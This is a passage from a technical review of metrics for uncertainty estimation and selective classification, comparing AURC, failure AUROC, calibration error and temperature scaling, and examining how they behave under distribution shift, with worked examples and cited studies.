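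A high failure AUROC can also mislead readers about how much work a reviewer would have. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026) warns that the metric may look optimistic when errors are rare. If 1,000 predictions include ten mistakes and the failure AUROC is 0.95, then on average 5% of the 990 correct predictions have a higher uncertainty score than a given mistake. A reviewer who starts with the least certain cases would therefore check about 50 correct predictions before reaching a typical mistake.

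The glioma study adds average precision, which is sensitive to this. The analyst checks cases from least to most certain, records the share of checked cases that were wrong each time a mistake turns up, and averages those shares. For the ten cases, this gives (1/1 + 2/4 + 3/8)/3 = 0.625. A useless score would get about 0.3, the error rate.

Papers use the name "prediction rejection ratio" for different quantities. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026), a study of software that turns sentences into graphs of their meaning, calculates it from the average quality of the retained outputs. That version gives 0.42 for the ten cases instead of 0.33, and it no longer equals 2 × failure AUROC − 1. *ReDAct* (2026) also uses retained outputs, but stops once half the outputs have been rejected, because very high rejection rates can inflate the apparent quality. That version gives about 0.33 for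 the ten cases, but the match is a coincidence. The equality with 2 × failure AUROC − 1 also fails for graded errors, such as the quality of a translation, because failure AUROC needs every prediction to be right or wrong.

### The case against AURC

Traub and colleagues object that AURC gives too much weight to confident mistakes. A mistake at position j raises the retained-only error by 1/k whenever the model keeps k ≥ j predictions, so it adds

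(1/n)·(1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/n)

to AURC. The table shows what a mistake adds in a set of ten cases.

| Position of the mistake | Added to AURC | Added to error-retention area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most certain) | 0.293 | 0.095 |
| 3 | 0.143 | 0.075 |
| 7 | 0.048 | 0.035 |
| 10 (least certain) | 0.010 | 0.005 |

Case 3 alone contributes 0.143 of the total AURC of 0.201. The imbalance grows with the size of the test set. With 10,000 cases, a mistake at the top of the list adds about 14 times as much to AURC as one in the middle, but only twice as much to the error-retention area.

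As a result, AURC can be better for a system that is worse in both accuracy and ranking. Suppose one classifier makes two mistakes in ten predictions, at positions 1 and 10, and another makes three, at positions 4, 5 and 6. The first has higher accuracy (0.80 versus 0.70) and higher failure AUROC (0.50 versus 0.43), but its AURC is worse (0.303 versus 0.259). Its error-retention area is better, as expected (0.100 versus 0.165).

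Traub and colleagues found the same reversal on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They compared DG-Res, which learns during training when to withhold an answer, with MCD-PE, which runs a network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures the entropy of the averaged probabilities. DG-Res had better accuracy and ranking but a worse AURC. The researchers attribute the worse AURC to a few of DG-Res's 446 mistakes, which it made with very high confidence. The photographs behind such mistakes were often ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may also amplify the effect of labelling errors.

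### Five requirements and a benchmark

Traub and colleagues set five requirements for a summary that covers all thresholds:

- It should depend on both accuracy and ranking.
- It should improve whenever one of these improves and the other stays the same.
- It should measure ranking by how far the order is from the best one, as failure AUROC does.
- It should work with any uncertainty score, including one that isn't a probability.
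- It should work with other measures of error, such as the overlap between a predicted tumour outline and the true one.

They find that, among the measures they considered, only the error-retention area meets all five requirements. AURC fails the second and third. Failure AUROC doesn't reflect accuracy and can't handle graded errors. The Brier score and log loss need probabilities. They also depend on calibration, so they can get worse when the ranking improves.

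The second requirement is hard to dispute for a general benchmark. The third is more of a choice, since it takes failure AUROC as the standard. The error-retention area meets it because that area contains failure AUROC. Someone who thinks confident mistakes deserve extra weight has no reason to accept the third requirement.

To see whether the choice matters in practice, the researchers compared 13 uncertainty scores on six image datasets. They ranked the scores by AURC and by the error-retention area on 500 resampled versions of each test set. The top three scores differed between the two measures on five of the six datasets. Significance tests indicated that each measure's ranking was stable, so the researchers conclude that the differences come from the measures and not from chance variation in the test data.

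On the original CIFAR-10 test set, DG-Res moved from eighth place by AURC to third by the error-retention area. On slides of lymph node tissue, no score changed place. But a change of rank can reflect a tiny difference. On BREEDS, a set of everyday photographs, six of the 13 scores had areas between 0.00686 and 0.00698, so a developer would lose little by picking any of them.

### Why the F1 area can fall as accuracy rises

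Traub and colleagues show that the area under the F1-retention curve breaks their second requirement. With a perfect ranking, it equals

2·acc·[1 + ln((1 + 1/acc)/4)]

This expression rises with accuracy only up to an accuracy of about 0.56, and then falls.

| Accuracy, with a perfect ranking | F1-retention area |
|---|---|
| 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 1.00 | 0.61 |

A classifier that is always right therefore scores worse than one that is wrong 44% of the time. At low retention fractions, the perfect classifier has deferred many right answers, which lowers its recall and so its F1, while the less accurate classifier has fewer right answers to defer. The comparison in the *Shifts* weather task is fairly safe because both systems had accuracies close to 0.56, where the expression is almost flat. The score would not be a safe way to compare classifiers with accuracies of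 80% and 95%.

### Reasons to keep AURC

The extra weight on confident mistakes can be an advantage for someone who relies on answers that nobody checks. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, AURC estimates the expected error among the retained cases if the retention fraction is equally likely to take any value. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* cites the objection from Traub and colleagues but still uses AURC. It shows that the weights average one, so AURC shifts weight towards confident predictions without changing the total weight in the ordinary error. A prediction that is more certain than 99% of the others has a weight of −ln(0.01) = 4.6, and one in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69.

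A follow-up, *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025), compares this weighting to an inverse focal loss, which reverses ordinary focal loss by giving confident predictions more influence.

*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) gives the most direct answer. It evaluates detectors that pass their least certain Android apps to an analyst. The analyst never reviews a malicious app that the detector confidently accepts as harmless, so the paper keeps excess AURC, which emphasises confident errors. In its tests, excess AURC and the error-retention area ranked the methods in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The paper also reports F1 separately, which helps because excess AURC depends partly on accuracy. The detector with the best F1 did not have the best excess AURC at any of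 the four monthly labelling budgets.

The assumption that every retention fraction is equally likely is the weakest part of the case for AURC. With 10,000 cases, about three quarters of the weight on the most confident mistake comes from points where the model keeps at most a tenth of its predictions. Few organisations would discard nine in ten of a classifier's answers. If the analyst averages only over retention fractions above one half, every mistake in the more certain half has the same weight, and much of the objection to AURC disappears. Traub and colleagues likewise suggest computing their own area over only part of the range when the rest is irrelevant to the application.

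### When the retention fraction is known

The area under a retention curve can hide the one value a clinic needs. The three rankings in the next table have the same accuracy (three mistakes among ten predictions), failure AUROC and error-retention area.

| Positions of the mistakes | Error-retention area | AURC | Error over all cases, 8 kept | Error over all cases, 4 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 10 | 0.115 | 0.324 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
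| 3, 7, 10 | 0.115 | 0.201 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 5, 7, 8 | 0.115 | 0.166 | 0.3 | 0 |

A clinic that can check two cases in ten should choose the ranking in the first row, which leaves a third as many mistakes as the one in the last row. If it went by AURC, it would choose the last row instead, and it couldn't use the error-retention area to decide because the area is the same for both. A clinic that can check six in ten should choose the last row.

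When the workload fixes the retention fraction in advance, the error at that fraction is a better summary than the area under the curve. Traub and colleagues agree, and recommend their area measure only for developing and comparing methods in general. Malinin and colleagues also report results at 95% retention, because the areas summarise many possible operating points. *ShiftGuard* reports the error among retained cases at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% retention alongside its AURC.

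Some organisations start from a tolerable error instead of a workload. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, reports the share of predictions a system can keep at a given target error. If at most 20% of the predictions it keeps may be wrong, the ten-case classifier can keep six. A threshold tends to look better than it is when it is chosen on the same data used to test it, so the study uses an algorithm to set the threshold from the target error and a chosen level of statistical confidence, then checks the result on held-out data.

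The error on new data may still miss the target. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) measures the average distance between the target error and the error a language model reaches on test questions. It reports this distance alongside excess AURC, because a good ranking doesn't guarantee a well-placed threshold.

### Mistakes with different costs

Every number in the tables above weights all mistakes equally. Lei and colleagues prove that AURC and excess AURC stay the same if a serious mistake and a minor one swap places in the ranking. So do failure AUROC and the error-retention area when they are computed only from whether each prediction is right or wrong. Lei and colleagues also show that AURC can be better for the system whose mistakes do more harm.

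The error-retention area can account for the harm each mistake does if the analyst multiplies the mistake's weight by that harm. Suppose one of the three mistakes in the ten-case example is a missed cancer, ten times as harmful as either of the others. If the missed cancer is case 3, the harm-weighted area is 10 × 0.075 + 0.035 + 0.005 = 0.79. If it is case 10, the area is 0.075 + 0.035 + 10 × 0.005 = 0.16. AURC is 0.201 either way.

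It is difficult to determine how serious each error would be. For their benchmark of 15,000 questions, Lei and colleagues had language models judge which questions in a group of four would have the worst and the mildest consequences if a model failed on them. These judgements had a rank correlation of 0.71 with people's. They then scored 20 language models by their own area measure, which weights errors by their consequences and runs from 0 to 1, with higher values better. Qwen 3.5 Plus, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiMo V2.5 all answered about 61% of the answerable questions correctly but scored 0.76, 0.82 and 0.75. The seriousness of their errors explains only part of this spread, since the models also differed in how often they declined questions that had no proper answer. The main comparison recorded only whether a model answered or refused, so it didn't test how finely the models could rank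 their own answers.

None of these areas measures whether an uncertainty score can also serve as a probability. In *ECUASₙ* (2026), which proposes another set of cost-based measures, recalibration often greatly improved ECE but barely changed AURC.

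## Does better calibration improve the ranking of errors?

Recalibration can lower ECE without changing which predictions a reviewer would see first. A better-calibrated model can also be worse at ranking its errors. In *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) describe two models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay the same. Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is always 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. Model A is better calibrated, but only Model B's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

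An investor who acts only on model B's predictions with a confidence of 0.6 never acts on a wrong one. With model A, every prediction has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the investor can't use the confidence to avoid the errors.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.40 | A |
| ECE | 0 | 0.40 | A |
| Log loss | 0.23 | 0.93 | A |
| Brier score (0 to 2) | 0.096 | 0.54 | A |
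| AURC | 0.05 | 0.23 | A |
| Area under error-retention curve | 0.025 | 0.18 | A |
| Excess AURC | 0.049 | 0 | B |
| Failure AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | B |
| Share of answers kept at 99% accuracy | 0 | 0.40 | B |

The log loss and Brier score assume that each model divides the remaining probability equally between the other two classes. Galil and colleagues report an AURC of 0.12 for model B, but the definition gives 0.23, and model A has the lower AURC in either case.

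Which model is better depends on the retention fraction, r. If a reviewer handles the remaining cases and is always right, model A leaves an error of 0.05r over the whole dataset. Model B leaves no error until r reaches 0.4, and an error of r − 0.4 after that. Model B therefore leaves fewer mistakes when r is below about 0.42. Model A is better for someone who has to use every answer.

Model B's miscalibration is easy to correct. Mapping 0.6 to 1 and 0.4 to 0 would make each answer's confidence equal its true chance of being right, and the failure AUROC would still be 1. No mapping of confidences can improve the ranking of model A's errors, because all its answers have the same confidence.

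### Maps that keep the order

Suppose a recalibration map g is strictly increasing, so that a higher confidence always becomes a higher new confidence, and suppose the predicted classes stay the same. For any two cases i and j,

c_i > c_j exactly when g(c_i) > g(c_j)

and cases that were tied remain tied. Sorting by the new confidence therefore gives the same list as sorting by the old one. For every k, the k most certain predictions are the same predictions and contain the same mistakes, so the error at every retention fraction is unchanged. The failure AUROC, AURC and every other summary of the curve are unchanged too.

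Temperature scaling is a map of this kind when there are two classes. If d is the gap between the two logits, the confidence is σ(d) before scaling and σ(d/T) afterwards. Both rise with d, so temperature scaling never changes the retention curve of a two-class model.

Recalibration can still change which cases the system defers if the threshold is a probability. With a threshold of 0.8, the classifier in the ten-case example keeps five predictions before temperature scaling and three after, which moves the system to a different point on the same retention curve.

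The proof doesn't cover maps that give different confidences the same value. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) first list isotonic regression and histogram binning among the methods that preserve the ranking, but later warn that binning destroys the order within each bin. The warning is correct. Replacing the ten confidences with the observed frequencies of their three bins lowers the failure AUROC from 0.67 to 0.64. The isotonic fit to the same cases raises it to 0.79, but only because the algorithm used their outcomes to decide which cases to tie. On new data, tying cases helps only if their original order was worse than chance.

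Like the correction for class weighting, a strictly increasing map of an event's probability can keep patients in order by risk but change their order by uncertainty, even if the predicted classes stay the same. For example, if Platt scaling subtracts 1 from two patients' logits, disease probabilities of 0.90 and 0.20 become 0.77 and 0.08. Confidence in the predicted class goes from 0.90 and 0.80 to 0.77 and 0.92, so the first patient's prediction changes from the more confident of the two to the less confident.

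### Why temperature matters with three or more classes

With more classes, the confidence depends on the gap between the top logit and each of the others. Writing d_j for the gap to class j,

confidence = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−d_j/T))

where the sum runs over all the classes except the predicted one. Two cases can respond differently to the same temperature.

| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
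|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, −10 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

In the first case, one other class scores close to the predicted class and the third scores far below it. In the second, both other classes score moderately below the predicted class. Raising the temperature gives more weight to lower-scoring classes, so the second case loses more confidence, and the two cases swap places in the confidence ranking at a temperature of about 1.44. The swap improves the ranking if the first prediction is right and the second is wrong, and worsens it if the reverse is true.

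At very low temperatures, ranking by confidence approaches ranking by the gap between the top two logits. At very high temperatures, it approaches ranking by the gap between the top logit and the average of all the logits. Either ranking may identify mistakes better, depending on the model. The temperature is fitted using log loss, which doesn't measure the ranking separately.

Two cases swap places in the confidence ranking if the temperature at which their confidences are equal lies anywhere between 1 and the fitted temperature. Rabanser and Papernot expect swaps to be rare, because two cases have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures and only if their logits are finely matched, but this understates how many pairs could swap. We need experiments to find out how many pairs do swap and whether the swaps improve the ranking.

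### Evidence from 523 ImageNet classifiers

Galil and colleagues tested 523 trained classifiers from two public collections, using confidence as the score. They fitted each classifier's temperature on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and tested on the other 45,000. Temperature scaling improved the failure AUROC of most classifiers, and the researchers describe the benefit as large and consistent.

After temperature scaling, models with a fitted temperature below 1, which raises confidence, tended to rank their errors better, while models with a temperature above 1 tended to rank them worse. This weakens the usual argument for temperature scaling, which is that it corrects overconfident networks, because those networks need a temperature above 1. The fitted temperature did not similarly predict whether ECE would improve. Temperature scaling raised ECE for some models because it minimises log loss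 rather than ECE.

Across all the models, better calibration went with moderately better ranking, with a rank correlation of −0.44 between ECE and failure AUROC. The relationship was stronger among 33 ResNets, at −0.74, but it reversed among 28 models of the XCiT family, a kind of image transformer. Their correlation was +0.76, so the better-calibrated models usually ranked errors worse. A developer who chose an XCiT for its low ECE would probably get one of the family's weaker models for deferral.

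Knowledge distillation, which trains one network to imitate the outputs of another, improved both calibration and the ranking of errors more than the other training methods in the study. Some ViT models also did well on both, and one could keep 47% of its answers with 99% accuracy. These results compare different models, so they show that the two properties can improve together, but not that one causes the other.

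### When training for calibration blurs the ranking

In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) looked mainly at methods that change the training. They trained several image networks with and without mixup, label smoothing, focal loss and two other methods, and repeated each experiment three times. The table shows some of their results for a 110-layer ResNet on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The last row shows results for a combination of two training methods that the researchers chose in order to improve error ranking.

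| Training | ECE | Failure AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.041 | 0.908 | 0.0099 |
| Mixup | 0.030 | 0.869 | 0.0151 |
| Focal loss | 0.016 | 0.907 | 0.0107 |
| Flat-minima methods | 0.005 | 0.938 | 0.0056 |

Mixup improved calibration but clearly worsened the ranking of errors. Label smoothing worsened the ranking more, with a failure AUROC of 0.819. Focal loss cut ECE by more than half and left the ranking almost unchanged.

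According to Zhu and colleagues, mixup and label smoothing cause this damage by lowering confidence on all cases, including easy ones that the network would otherwise get right with high confidence. Overall ECE falls, but correct predictions become underconfident and their confidence scores overlap more with those of errors. In an extreme case, a network could be right on 80 cases with a confidence of 0.99 and wrong on 20 with a confidence of 0.90. It is overconfident, but it gives every error a lower confidence than every correct prediction, so its failure AUROC is 1. If new training gave all 100 cases a confidence of 0.80, ECE would be zero, but the failure AUROC would drop to 0.5.

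Perfect calibration also limits how good the ranking can be. Among answers with a confidence of 0.9, one in ten must be wrong, and the score can't separate those errors from the right answers because they all have the same confidence. A perfectly calibrated score ranks errors perfectly only if it gives every right answer 1 and every wrong answer 0. A calibrated score can still rank errors better than chance, though. If half of a calibrated model's answers have a confidence of 0.9 and half have 0.6, its failure AUROC is 0.70.

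The case against mixup is less clear on other measures. With a threshold that kept 95% of the right answers, the mixup version of the ResNet let 41% of its mistakes through, compared with 45% for the ordinary version. The other three networks in the CIFAR-10 comparison also let fewer mistakes through with mixup. On CIFAR-100, mixup lowered AURC for three of the four networks but didn't consistently improve their excess AURC. For a wide ResNet, AURC fell even though the ranking got slightly worse, because the network became more accurate. The difference between AURC and excess AURC implies that its error rate fell from about 20% to 19%.

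Zhu and colleagues also tested temperature scaling, which made error ranking slightly worse when fitted on validation data. The gain was negligible even when they chose the temperature on the test set itself. A later study, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), likewise concludes that many popular calibration methods, applied during or after training, make errors harder to detect.

Two training methods that look for flat minima improved both calibration and the ranking of errors on CIFAR-10. Flat minima are weights whose loss stays low when the weights change a little. One method perturbs the weights during training, and the other averages weights from different stages of training. On CIFAR-100, weight averaging alone raised a wide ResNet's failure AUROC from 0.878 to 0.892, but its ECE got slightly worse, from 0.072 to 0.076.

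### The gap to a perfect ranking

Rabanser and Papernot compare a classifier's curve with the best one its accuracy allows. If a classifier with accuracy a ranked its answers perfectly, the kept answers would all be right up to a retention fraction of a. At a larger retention fraction r, their accuracy would be a/r. The selective-classification gap at any retention fraction is the ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy of the kept answers. For the ten cases with eight kept, the gap is 0.875 − 0.75 = 0.125. The average gap over all retention fractions equals the excess AURC.

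Even the best score can't always close the gap, because the input may not determine whether an answer is right. Suppose half of the cases have a 90% chance of being answered correctly, the other half have a 50% chance, and we keep half of all the cases. If we ranked the cases by their actual outcomes, every answer we kept would be right. If we ranked them by their true chances, about 90% would be right, and with a useless score, about 70%. The useless score's gap of 0.30 therefore consists of 0.10 that would remain if we ranked by the true chances and 0.20 that doing so would remove.

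The paper's full bound has five parts:

gap ≤ ε_Bayes + ε_approx + ε_rank + ε_stat + ε_misc

| Part | Source of the gap | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| ε_Bayes | Ambiguous inputs or noisy labels | Repeated or cleaner labels |
| ε_approx | A classifier weaker than the best possible one | A larger model, or distillation |
| ε_rank | A score that keeps the wrong cases | A score that uses more information |
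| ε_stat | Chance variation in a finite test set | More evaluation data |
| ε_misc | Imperfect optimisation or a change in the data | Better training, or adaptation to new data |

Ranking error, ε_rank, is the average true chance of being right among the cases that the best score would keep, minus the average among those that the actual score keeps. In the example it is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. Applying a strictly increasing map to the actual score can't change it. The statistical term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n test cases.

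The bound is more useful as a list of causes than as a numerical limit, because the gap can be larger than the sum of the bound's terms. The paper defines ε_approx for two classes as the average absolute difference between the chance that the classifier is right and the chance that the answer is "yes". This difference can be zero even for a weak classifier. If "yes" is correct in 10% of cases and the classifier always predicts "yes", the two chances are equal and ε_approx is zero, although the classifier is wrong 90% of the time. At a retention fraction of 0.1, the gap is 0.9, while ε_Bayes, ε_approx and ε_rank add up to 0.1.

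Redefining ε_approx as the accuracy lost relative to the best possible classifier on the kept cases doesn't fix the problem. ε_Bayes and ε_approx would then add up to the whole error rate among those cases, which is already at least as large as the gap. The parts would overlap, so a developer couldn't tell how much of the gap each one causes.

The experiments don't depend on that formula. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis that contains a version of the same work, reports CIFAR-100 results averaged over five runs. Each cell gives the average gap, then the ECE.

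| Method | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confidence | 0.086 / 0.142 | 0.033 / 0.052 | 0.031 / 0.066 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 / 0.008 | 0.033 / 0.045 | 0.032 / 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 / 0.116 | 0.028 / 0.034 | 0.028 / 0.046 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.065 / 0.019 | 0.026 / 0.026 | 0.026 / 0.030 |

Temperature scaling removed nearly all of the small network's calibration error but left its gap almost unchanged. The ensemble had a worse ECE than the temperature-scaled network but a much smaller gap.

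A smaller gap doesn't always mean a better ranking, because excess AURC also depends on accuracy. Rabanser and Papernot tested the language model Gemma 3 on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. The version with 12 billion parameters had an average gap of 0.082, compared with 0.107 for the version with 4 billion, but its accuracy was also higher, at 74.5% against 59.6%. With a useless score, the gaps would have been about 0.22 and 0.31. The larger model's gap was 37% of that value, and the smaller model's was 35%. By this measure, the larger model made fewer mistakes but was no better at ranking them. Some of the ensembles' advantage on CIFAR-100 may also come from higher accuracy. Temperature scaling avoids this problem because it never changes the answers.

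### What could reconcile the results

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Zhu and colleagues' strongest evidence of harm comes from methods such as mixup and label smoothing, which produce a different network. Galil and colleagues found a benefit from temperature scaling, which is applied to a network that is already trained. Zhu and colleagues found that temperature scaling did slight harm, and Rabanser and Papernot found that it had almost no effect, so only Galil and colleagues' ImageNet study found a clear gain from it.

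The fitted temperature probably explains part of that difference. The ordinary networks that Zhu and colleagues trained on CIFAR were generally overconfident, so they would need temperatures above 1. In the ImageNet study, temperature scaling also tended to worsen the ranking of errors for models of that kind, and the gains came mostly from models with temperatures below 1.

Label smoothing may partly explain why so many ImageNet models gained. It can make a network underconfident, which calls for a temperature below 1, and lowering the temperature gives more weight to the gap between the top two classes. Temperature scaling might then undo some of the blurring that training caused. But label smoothing can't fully explain the gains, because according to Galil and colleagues, the training recipes behind the ViT models with the best rankings also used it.

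The number of classes may matter too. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, two images can have very different sets of rival classes, which leaves more room for a temperature to reorder them than with CIFAR-10's ten. But Rabanser and Papernot used the same network designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and temperature scaling failed to narrow the gap on either, so having ten times as many classes was not enough to produce a gain. CIFAR-100 still has only a tenth as many classes as ImageNet. The 523 models are also less varied than their number suggests, because many share an architecture or a training recipe.

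A developer can easily settle the dispute for a particular model by computing the failure AUROC on held-out data before and after temperature scaling. Temperature scaling doesn't change the predicted classes, so any difference beyond chance comes from a change in the ranking.

### Methods that reorder cases

A score can improve the ranking more than a temperature can only if it uses information that the original confidence leaves out. Deep ensembles get this information from other networks. Averaging the networks' predictions lowers the confidence of answers on which their predictions differ, so two answers that one network ranks equally can end up far apart. Self-adaptive training relabels uncertain cases during training and adds a class for abstaining. Its gains in the CIFAR-100 experiments were smaller than the ensemble's, but it needs only one network.

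A learned correctness score comes from an additional model that predicts whether the classifier is right, often from the classifier's internal features. Rabanser and Papernot held out 20% of the training images, trained a small network to predict a ResNet-18's mistakes from its features, and compared the small network's squared error with that of the classifier's own confidence. On CIFAR-100, the small network gained a clear advantage over ordinary and temperature-scaled confidence during training, but little over self-adaptive training or the ensemble. This suggests that the ordinary network's features contained information about its mistakes that was missing from its confidence, and that better calibration hadn't recovered it.

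These additional models learn from the classifier's mistakes. Zhu and colleagues point out that a classifier with very high training accuracy makes few or none on its training data, so held-out cases are useful. More elaborate scores don't reliably beat plain confidence. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared scores from several research fields, including a learned correctness score called ConfidNet, and found that plain softmax confidence did best overall. They did not test deep ensembles.

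Reordering the answers can also make the ranking worse. Galil and colleagues ran each of 11 networks 30 times with random parts switched off and ranked the answers by the entropy of the averaged probabilities. The failure AUROC fell for all 11 networks, by 0.007 to 0.023. Vector scaling can also change the order, and Rabanser and Papernot cite work by Le-Coz and colleagues in which it consistently made the ranking worse.

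A developer who needs both a good ranking and calibrated probabilities can first choose the score that ranks errors best on validation data, whether or not it is a probability. The developer can then fit a strictly increasing map from that score to the chance that the answer is right, for example by Platt scaling with a positive slope. This gives the reviewer a usable probability of error without changing the retention curve.

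## What happens to calibration and error ranking when the data change?

A reliability diagram and a retention curve describe a classifier on one population. If a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see different patients, the same classifier's ECE, failure AUROC and deferral rate can change. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Its effects depend on what has changed.

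### Changes in inputs, class frequencies and labels

In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the chance of each label for a given input, P(y | x), stays the same. Suppose a model gives a disease probability of 0.8 to two equally large groups of patients. In the first group 90% are ill and in the second 70%, so 80% are ill overall and the model is calibrated. At another hospital, 90% of these patients are in the second group. The risk within each group is the same, but 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 72% are ill overall, so the model's prediction of 0.8 is too high. A model that predicted 0.9 for the first group and 0.7 for the second would have stayed calibrated.

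Error ranking can get worse even for a model that stays calibrated. The calibrated model from the earlier example has a confidence of 0.9 on half of its cases and 0.6 on the rest, and its failure AUROC is 0.70. If a shift puts 95% of cases in the less confident group, the model stays perfectly calibrated but its failure AUROC falls to 0.53, because nearly all answers, right or wrong, now have the same confidence.

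In a label shift, the class frequencies change, but the cases within each class look the same as before. As after class weighting, the odds of every prediction are off by the same factor. If the share of ill patients falls from 50% to 20%, the true odds are a quarter of the predicted ones. A predicted risk of 0.8 now corresponds to a true risk of 0.5, and a predicted risk of 0.2 to one of 0.06. Both answers had a confidence of 0.8, but "ill" is now right half the time and "healthy" 94% of the time. The order of patients by risk hasn't changed, but the uncertainty score is the same for both predictions even though the first is much more likely to be wrong.

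In a concept shift, P(y | x) changes. If a new guideline counts a mild abnormality as disease, scans that show it change from "healthy" to "diseased". The model's confident "healthy" predictions on those scans become confident mistakes, which damages calibration and usually error ranking too. Nobody can detect this shift from the scans alone, because they look the same as before.

An input can also belong to none of the model's classes, so any answer the model gives is wrong. Jaeger and colleagues call this a new-class shift. They point out that researchers had mostly tested uncertainty scores on familiar data or on new classes, and had neglected the changes in between, such as corrupted images and unfamiliar subtypes of a known class. These intermediate changes may well cause more of the errors in practice.

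### Recalibration fitted to familiar data

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran an early large comparison of uncertainty methods under shift. They trained image classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on 80 distorted versions of the test set (16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths). They also tested a model that predicts clicks on online adverts, after replacing some of its input categories with random ones. The table gives the median ECE over the shifted versions of each dataset, followed by the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded.

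| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advert clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.097 / 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.113 / 0.149 |
| Dropout at test time | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.085 / 0.116 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.100 / 0.141 |

Temperature scaling, fitted to clean validation data, still helped on the photographs, but its ECE rose sharply as the distortion increased. On the advert data, it made calibration worse. Ensembles performed best on heavily distorted photographs, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. On the advert data, their ECE was no better than the ordinary network's, but their Brier score was better.

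A temperature fitted on clean validation data can be too low once the data change. The earlier two-class network, whose confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.82 at a temperature of 2, is calibrated at that temperature if it is right 82% of the time. If blur then reduces its accuracy to 65% without changing the logits, the network is overconfident by 0.17 with this temperature and by 0.30 without it. Correcting the remaining error would require a temperature of about 4.8, which could not have been determined from the clean validation data.

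Recalibration can do harm after a shift if the network started out underconfident. Suppose a network has a confidence of 0.82 but is right 95% of the time. The fitted temperature is then 0.5, which raises its confidence to 0.95. If a shift cuts its accuracy to 82%, the original confidence is correct, while the recalibrated network is overconfident by 0.13. This may be what happened in a more recent study by Hekler and colleagues, which found that some newer image classifiers are underconfident. Recalibration improved these classifiers on clean and mildly corrupted images but could leave them worse than before under severe corruption. It raised ECE even on ImageNet-V2, a more moderate shift.

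### What later studies confirmed and revised

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied natural shifts, because artificial distortions don't show how a model copes with a new hospital or camera. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, with shifts that included different X-ray scanners, tissue stains and camera locations. They confirmed that ensembles improve calibration under shift. Classifiers built on large pretrained models were also better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, and after a further test the researchers attributed this to the pretraining rather than the models' size.

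Their main revision concerns temperature scaling. They added photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the calibration set, at about a tenth of its size. Plain temperature scaling then did at least as well under shift as a method designed for shifted data, but the addition often raised calibration error on familiar data. We would expect both results if the unrelated images simply lower confidence, which improves calibration when accuracy falls and worsens it otherwise.

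For ensembles, the same addition often made calibration worse. Fitting a temperature after averaging the networks gave better calibration on familiar data, while fitting one to each network before averaging gave better calibration under shift. An average of calibrated networks tends to be underconfident on familiar data, so its accuracy can fall somewhat before it becomes overconfident.

Neither ensembles nor recalibration solves the problem when the shift is severe. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested classifiers of satellite images with artificial cloud cover. At the third level of cloud, models pretrained on Earth-observation data had an ECE of 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. Ensembles helped only partly. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty can grow far from the training data, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar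 accuracy.

### Retina scans from another country

Those studies mainly measured calibration. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2021) tested error ranking with a benchmark called RETINA. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Medical experts had graded each retina photograph from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced form), and the models had to predict whether the grade was 2 or higher, the level at which guidelines recommend referral to an eye specialist.

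The training images came from EyePACS, a US collection of 35,126 training and 42,670 test images. For the country shift, the researchers tested the models on 2,929 images from APTOS, a noisier Indian collection taken with different equipment. About 41% of the APTOS images showed disease at grade 2 or above, compared with 19% in EyePACS, so the class frequencies changed as well as the images.

For the severity shift, the models trained on no images of grade 3 or 4 and were then tested on 3,524 images of only those grades. The two tasks pose different problems because severe disease often looks like an exaggerated form of the moderate disease in the training data.

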